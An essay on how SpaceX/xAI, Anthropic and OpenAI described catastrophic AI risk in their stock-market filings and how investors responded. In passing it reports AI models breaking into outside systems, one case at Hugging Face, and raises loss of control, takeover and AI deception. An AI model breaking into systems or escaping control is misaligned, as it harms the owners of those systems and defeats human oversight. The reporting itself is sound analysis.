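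| Safety measures | "Extensive safety protocols", which might not always protect the public | None described |
| Consequences for SpaceX | Reputational harm and legal liability | Fines, lawsuits, lost users and lost markets |

In both cases SpaceX explained how the harm would affect its business, as the SEC's rules require. The rocket passage shows that a company can do this and still tell investors plainly that people outside the company might die.

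SpaceX described not only rocket explosions, which have happened before, but also a disaster in orbit for which it gave no precedent. It said a cyberattack or other hostile act could disable many of its satellites and set off "a cascading collision event", leaving its own orbits and perhaps others unusable for a long time. The description takes two lines and covers the cause, the mechanism and the harm to other operators. SpaceX could have described an AI catastrophe just as briefly, even though no AI model has yet caused one.

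SpaceX also wants to combine the two businesses by running AI computers in orbit, on as many as a million satellites. It warned that the satellites will be hard to reach for repairs, and treated this as a financial problem because a broken part could mean a permanent loss of capacity. The risk factor on the hazards of space does not cover whether operators on the ground could always switch the computers off, which would concern anyone worried about AI takeover. They presumably could by radio, as with other satellites.

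SpaceX's risk section opens with a caveat that makes all its warnings harder to interpret. The company wrote that its references to past events are only examples, and do not indicate whether particular risks have "or have not occurred in the past". The caveat is probably a response to lawsuits like those over Alphabet's and Facebook's risk warnings. Given this caveat, a warning that xAI's models "could" do something does not imply that they have never done it. Courts may not let a general caveat excuse a misleading specific warning, but it still leaves investors knowing less.

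### What outsiders said was missing

While SpaceX was preparing to file, a group that included former OpenAI staff wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. They argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, according to an article reposted by Encode. The letter's co-authors included Guidelight AI Standards, a new non-profit founded by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser.

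The argument was that if xAI's safety record is worse than its competitors', its owner is more likely to face a ban or a lawsuit, so the owner's shares should be worth less. This is easier for an investor to use than a warning about extinction, because an investor can accept it without having any opinion on extinction.

In another complaint, made four days after the listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group told the SEC that the filing did not mention an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the takeover, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had warned that "continued turnover" might hurt morale and make it harder to expand its AI business, but almost any technology company could give that warning, and investors could not tell from it that the co-founders had left. Their departure could matter for safety as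 well as profit, because the people who built a model often know best where it might fail.

### Why length is a poor measure

Journalists have mostly compared these filings by length. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14 per cent. The share in Anthropic's draft was more than twice as high, and its risk factors took up nearly twice as many pages as the description of its business.

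Mills compared word counts, which do not depend on margins or type size.

| Company | Words in risk section |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta, at its listing | 15,600 |

Quantinuum builds quantum computers, which few people expect to escape human control, but its risk section is more than three times as long as Meta's and almost three quarters as long as Anthropic's. The comparison with Meta partly reflects a change in lawyers' habits, because Meta listed in 2012, when it was still called Facebook, and many large companies' risk sections have grown since then.

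Catastrophic risk also takes up very little space in even the longest section, which is Anthropic's. The sentence about existential risk has 61 words, or about one in every 1,100 words of the section. Without it, the section would be about a twelfth of a page shorter and still the longest in the chart. SpaceX could have added a sentence of the same length, probably without changing its page count.

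Much of the rest is repetition. thezvi described such documents as mostly "repetitious boilerplate" and noted that Anthropic makes many of its points several times. SpaceX warns at least 15 times in the first 20 pages of its risk section, with tiny variations, of harm to its "business, financial condition, results of operations, and future prospects". This length can hide a warning. The sentence about humanity takes 15 seconds to read in an Anthropic risk section that takes more than four and a half hours, at 250 words a minute.

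A better test of a warning is whether a competitor could have published it under its own name. Investors can learn something about SpaceX from the passage on Grok's "Spicy" mode, which only SpaceX could have published, whereas "AI deception" would fit any developer's filing.

### Reasons for saying little

AI brings in little of SpaceX's revenue, which may explain the company's silence, but it was the main thing shareholders were paying for. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put the AI unit's revenue, including revenue from X, at $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of the company's total. Customers were mainly paying for satellite internet. But AI accounted for 76 per cent of SpaceX's capital spending in the same quarter, and the unit's operating loss of $2.5 billion turned what would have been a profit for the company into a loss. The damage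 a model could do also doesn't depend on how much revenue it earns.

Legal caution usually makes risk sections longer, so it doesn't convincingly explain the omission of "loss of control" either. SpaceX's lawyers had already listed toxicity and sycophancy and could easily have added it. They may have worried that naming the danger would lead the SEC or investors to ask what xAI does about it, which would be a reason to leave it out if the company had no good answer.

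SpaceX may not believe in the risk. It says its risk section reflects the company's "beliefs and opinions" about what could seriously hurt it, and that risks it currently considers immaterial may become important later. Read literally, this means SpaceX considers catastrophic AI risk immaterial unless it names that risk elsewhere. But Musk, who runs the company and controls most of its votes, has been calling AI a threat to humanity's existence for more than a decade. He may think that xAI reduces the danger, or that a threat to everyone is no reason to avoid SpaceX's shares in particular. The law on materiality gives the second view some support. Still, an investor would want to know whether Musk might one day hold back a Grok model because he feared it.

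SpaceX's lawyers most likely adapted familiar wording. They put AI and X in the same risk factor, which mostly covers problems a social network already faces, such as privacy, illegal content, young users and advertising. There, AI is another source of harmful posts, and there is no obvious place to discuss a model that acts by itself. Lawyers also had few if any extinction warnings to copy before Anthropic filed.

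Timing also explains part of the difference. SpaceX listed in June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, before Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages. Anthropic filed publicly after all three events, though some of the filing's wording may date from June.

SpaceX's first annual report should help to separate these explanations. By then its lawyers will have seen Anthropic's wording and will know about the summer's incidents. The company will also have the statutory safe harbour for its predictions, which it lacked at its IPO. If the report still describes AI mainly as a source of offensive content, old templates and bad timing will be much weaker explanations.

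### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 22 May 2026, according to SmartAsset's personal finance guide *OpenAI Stock IPO*. OpenAI can keep the risk factors private until 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company pitches its shares to large investors.

In September Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, and SmartAsset reports that the company wants to focus on safety concerns about increasingly capable systems. If that is the reason, the focus on safety is also delaying the document in which OpenAI would have to describe the danger to the public. Meanwhile OpenAI has kept raising money privately, including about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

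OpenAI's May draft predates the Hugging Face break-in, so the company will have to update it to avoid the kind of lawsuit that Alphabet and Facebook faced.

Any warning about extinction will be harder to interpret. OpenAI's lawyers now have an example that has been through SEC review. If they borrow Anthropic's phrase "catastrophic or existential risks", investors will not be able to tell whether OpenAI's directors share the fear or its lawyers copied a competitor. OpenAI could remove the doubt by including details about itself, such as a test result that would make it withhold a finished model.

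## How investors have responded

Share prices respond only slightly to risk factors, and researchers have mostly studied ordinary business risks. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was the first chance to see how public investors treat a warning about human extinction. The listing raised more money than any previous stock market debut, but this is much weaker evidence of investors' beliefs than it seems.

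### Research on risk factors

*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,076 annual reports for the fiscal years 2005 to 2008, when the SEC had just begun requiring companies to include risk factors. It used software to count the words in each risk section, including more than 300 terms associated with risk. Riskier companies wrote longer risk sections, and companies with more debt devoted more of the section to financial risk, so the warnings were not pure boilerplate.

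The researchers then tested whether investors learned anything from the warnings. After adjusting for what investors could already see, such as a company's size, debt and past volatility, they found that longer risk sections still went with slightly riskier shares over the following year. A company at the 75th percentile for risk words had a beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, about 2.5 per cent higher than one at the 25th. A rise of that size would take the average company's beta from about 0.92 to 0.94. Companies that wrote more than expected also had lower returns around the filing date, which suggests that investors were reacting to the report itself.

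*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific each risk section was, rather than how long, by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the number of words. A company scores higher for writing that its China business relies on Microsoft than for writing that a geographic segment relies on a supplier. The more specific the section, the more the share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing, and the more the shares traded.

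The researchers tested whether companies that write specific warnings simply have more volatile share prices. They compared companies' scores from 2006 filings with price movements between 2001 and 2004, before the SEC required these sections, and found no relationship. Specific warnings also seemed to help analysts at Morgan Stanley, who give each company an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation. The gap between the two valuations reliably predicted how far the share price would differ from the analyst's main forecast, but only for companies with more specific risk factors.

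Anthropic's sentence about existential risk would score close to zero on this measure, because it attributes the fear to unnamed people and gives no probability. A sentence about paying SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month for computing would score much higher. If these results carry over to AI companies, investors should have reacted more to the computing contract than to the warning about existential risk. The warning is also too short to add much to Campbell and colleagues' word count.

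The results may not carry over. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most of the academic evidence relies on data from before the financial crisis. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a later study of 50 large companies, whose risk factors were typically vague and repetitive. Managers may also write more about risk when they know trouble is coming, in which case the shares would have become riskier whatever they wrote.

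Researchers cannot use the same method on Anthropic's prospectus, because the shares had no market price before the warning appeared. But if Anthropic adds a sharper warning to a later quarterly report, they could compare the share price before and after. According to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, companies that update their risk factors have significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies that do not.

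### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

The press had reported the existential risk warning by the end of September, about seven weeks before the shares began trading. In early October prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. After the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Both cuts followed financial news, although buyers could also have read the full risk section after 26 October.

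Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, SmartAsset reported. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 24 million sold by existing shareholders. Investors had ordered more than $500 billion worth, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That is about six times the value of the shares on offer.

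| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% |
| 24 November | Closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time | Nvidia had led a rally in AI shares the day before |
| 25 November | Fell as low as $73.85 | |
| 30 November | Rose about 7% at the opening | Anthropic delayed its next model |
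| 1 December | Closed at $110.76 | |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04 | Anthropic had backed new US encryption guidance the day before |

The first day's prices are from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the fall in the index that day is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The close on 24 November is from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the low a day later is from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The December closes are from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*.

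The shares gained 64 per cent between the low on 25 November and the close on 3 December. The warning in the prospectus was the same on both days, so it cannot easily explain either the fall or the recovery.

Journalists gave other reasons for the fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* listed stretched valuations, expensive data centres, rising interest rates, sales by insiders and competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic's shares did not rise in the rally of 23 November, which began when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, an advocate of open-weight models, as its chief executive. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause of the next day's fall was not immediately clear.

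Insiders' share sales are weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect a disaster. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares, but this was less than 2 per cent of their holdings.

Public fear of AI may still have affected the price through politics, because investors who dismiss talk of extinction can lose money if voters believe it. WGCU reported that technology shares fell after the November midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry.

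### What strong demand can show

Investors may have believed the warning and still placed $500 billion of orders, because any discount they wanted for the risk was probably already in the price they were willing to pay. By November they had long known about the danger from the leaked draft, Amodei's essays and the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

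Investors can also believe a warning and buy anyway. Suppose an investor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an AI disaster makes Anthropic's shares worthless, and that they will otherwise be worth $120. On average, she expects them to be worth $96, so $83 is a bargain. If she fears extinction, which would wipe out her other investments too, she has even less reason to avoid these shares.

Order figures also leave out investors who read about existential risk and decided not to buy. Those who did place orders had a reason to ask for more shares than they wanted if they expected to receive only part of their order. Later, funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think about AI, because Anthropic is due to join the index on 21 December, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

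Measuring the effect of the warning would require an identical company that sold shares without giving it. SpaceX is the closest available comparison, since its section on AI laws did not mention mass deaths. Its shares rose from an offer price of $135 to more than $200, fell to about $108, and were back near $135 when Anthropic listed. This suggests that a share price can swing widely in its first few months without a warning about extinction. But SpaceX earns most of its revenue from businesses other than AI, so the comparison cannot show how the same warning would have affected its share price.

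The sale shows that a company can mention existential risk in its prospectus and still raise a record sum. Executives who omit such a warning for fear of ruining their listing now have a counterexample, though this warning was a single vague sentence. Investors might have reacted differently to a blunt one that gave a probability.

### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates could be a better guide to whether investors expect extinction than one company's share price. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that people would save less if they expected AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. People who expected to be richer would need their savings less, and people who expected to die would not expect to spend them. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract money, so either expectation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted)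 interest rates.

A simplified version of a standard economic formula shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, γ is how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth is 2 per cent, γ is 1 and p is zero, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If people instead expect growth of 10 per cent, the rate rises to 11 per cent. With growth at 2 per cent, if everyone shared Evan Hubinger's view that the chance of extinction within a decade is at least 10 per cent, p would be about 1 per cent a year and the rate would be about 4 per cent.

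Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in 2023, when long-term real interest rates were low, and concluded that markets did not expect either outcome soon. The low rates are reasonable evidence against the idea that most investors secretly expected to die. They don't rule out that investors saw a smaller risk, because a yearly chance of one in a thousand would raise rates by only a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves them.

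By November 2026, The Straits Times was reporting that interest rates were rising, but this does not show that investors had become afraid. Either heavy borrowing to build data centres or hope of an economic boom could push rates up on its own.

The argument is even weaker for catastrophes that most people survive. Someone who expects to survive a pandemic that wrecks the economy has a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. If some investors feared extinction and others feared a smaller disaster, their effects on rates could therefore cancel out.

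### The Pentagon dispute

How investors respond when they see a company give something up might reveal more about them than how they respond to a warning. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the first large example. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, the month the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In May they invested another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

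Investors were willing to fund a company that had defied the US government on principle, but they may not have liked the decision. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before, and that growth could easily outweigh the loss of one customer. The dispute might have lowered the May valuation, or raised it if the refusal impressed other customers.

A high valuation for Anthropic could mean that investors admire its caution, or that they expect it to grow quickly despite that caution, because they cannot buy its safety policies separately from Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Before the listing, SAN suggested the first interpretation, that a premium valuation would indicate that the market prefers safety over speed.

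### OpenAI's pauses and its funding round

OpenAI gave up more. In the second half of 2026 it paused some of its training, and in late September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. It also postponed its stock market listing, which could delay the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's investment.

In early November OpenAI secured about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was seeking up to $20 billion. SmartAsset reported that the company's earlier goal was at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. The round could be cited as evidence that investors punish caution, because it had shrunk and the valuation was 11 per cent below the target, or that they reward it, because OpenAI was worth nearly 50 per cent more than in March.

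Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pauses. The rise since March has an obvious commercial explanation, because OpenAI reportedly told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. The shortfall also has a commercial explanation, because technology shares were falling that autumn. Prospective buyers of Anthropic cut their top estimate by at least a third over roughly the same weeks, although Anthropic had neither shelved a model nor postponed its listing. OpenAI might also have missed its reported target anyway, since a target is only what a seller hopes to get.

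No one can tell whether the pauses mattered without knowing what investors asked about them. If a lead investor had demanded either a lower price because of the shelved model or a promise that OpenAI would resume training by a certain date, that would be good evidence that investors penalized the company for pausing. Such demands would normally stay in private documents.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

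On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan.

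Shareholders' approval of the safety pause is only one possible explanation for the rise in the shares. They had already been recovering since the previous week, and on the same day analysts at the investment bank Baird began covering Anthropic with a positive rating and a target price of $125, according to UA.News. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed these claims as overblown, but an investor who believed them could have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was extraordinarily powerful and bought shares for that reason, as critics who regard AI warnings as advertising would expect.

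The delay also cost investors too little to be a good test of their patience. If shareholders want a return of 10 per cent a year, postponing all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks makes the shares worth about 1 per cent less. The real cost was probably lower, because the company could keep selling its existing models. A loss of 1 per cent is hard to detect in a share price that fell 13 per cent in one day during its first week of trading.

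The delay should not have been a great surprise either. When the shares began trading, Amodei had promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. People who bought shares after that had reason to expect delays, and may have been relieved that this one was short.

A longer delay would test investors more, and Anthropic may extend this one if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. On the same assumptions, a full year's delay would reduce the value of the shares by about 9 per cent, not counting customers lost to rivals. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. For now, Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days, which shareholders have even less reason to oppose.

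### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can vote for more caution without selling their shares, so votes could show concern about safety separately from opinions about the share price. But they have mostly voted on more immediate problems. In 2024, Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders rejected proposals for reports on misinformation from generative AI, and Apple's rejected one for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. These proposals were not about mass deaths or loss of control, so the votes are weak evidence of how investors see catastrophic risk.

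The overall result can also hide what outside investors want. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies. If a founder with 60 per cent of the votes opposes a proposal and it wins 18 per cent, then 45 per cent of the votes the founder did not control supported it. Apple has no controlling founder, so its results are easier to interpret.

Funds that invest across the whole market have a particular reason to support a proposal on catastrophic risk, because an AI disaster could also damage their other holdings. A safety rule that reduced the developer's profit would still benefit these funds if it made such a disaster sufficiently less likely.

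Anthropic's founders have a majority of votes on ordinary matters, so they could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported, such as one asking for a yearly estimate of how many people the company's models might kill.
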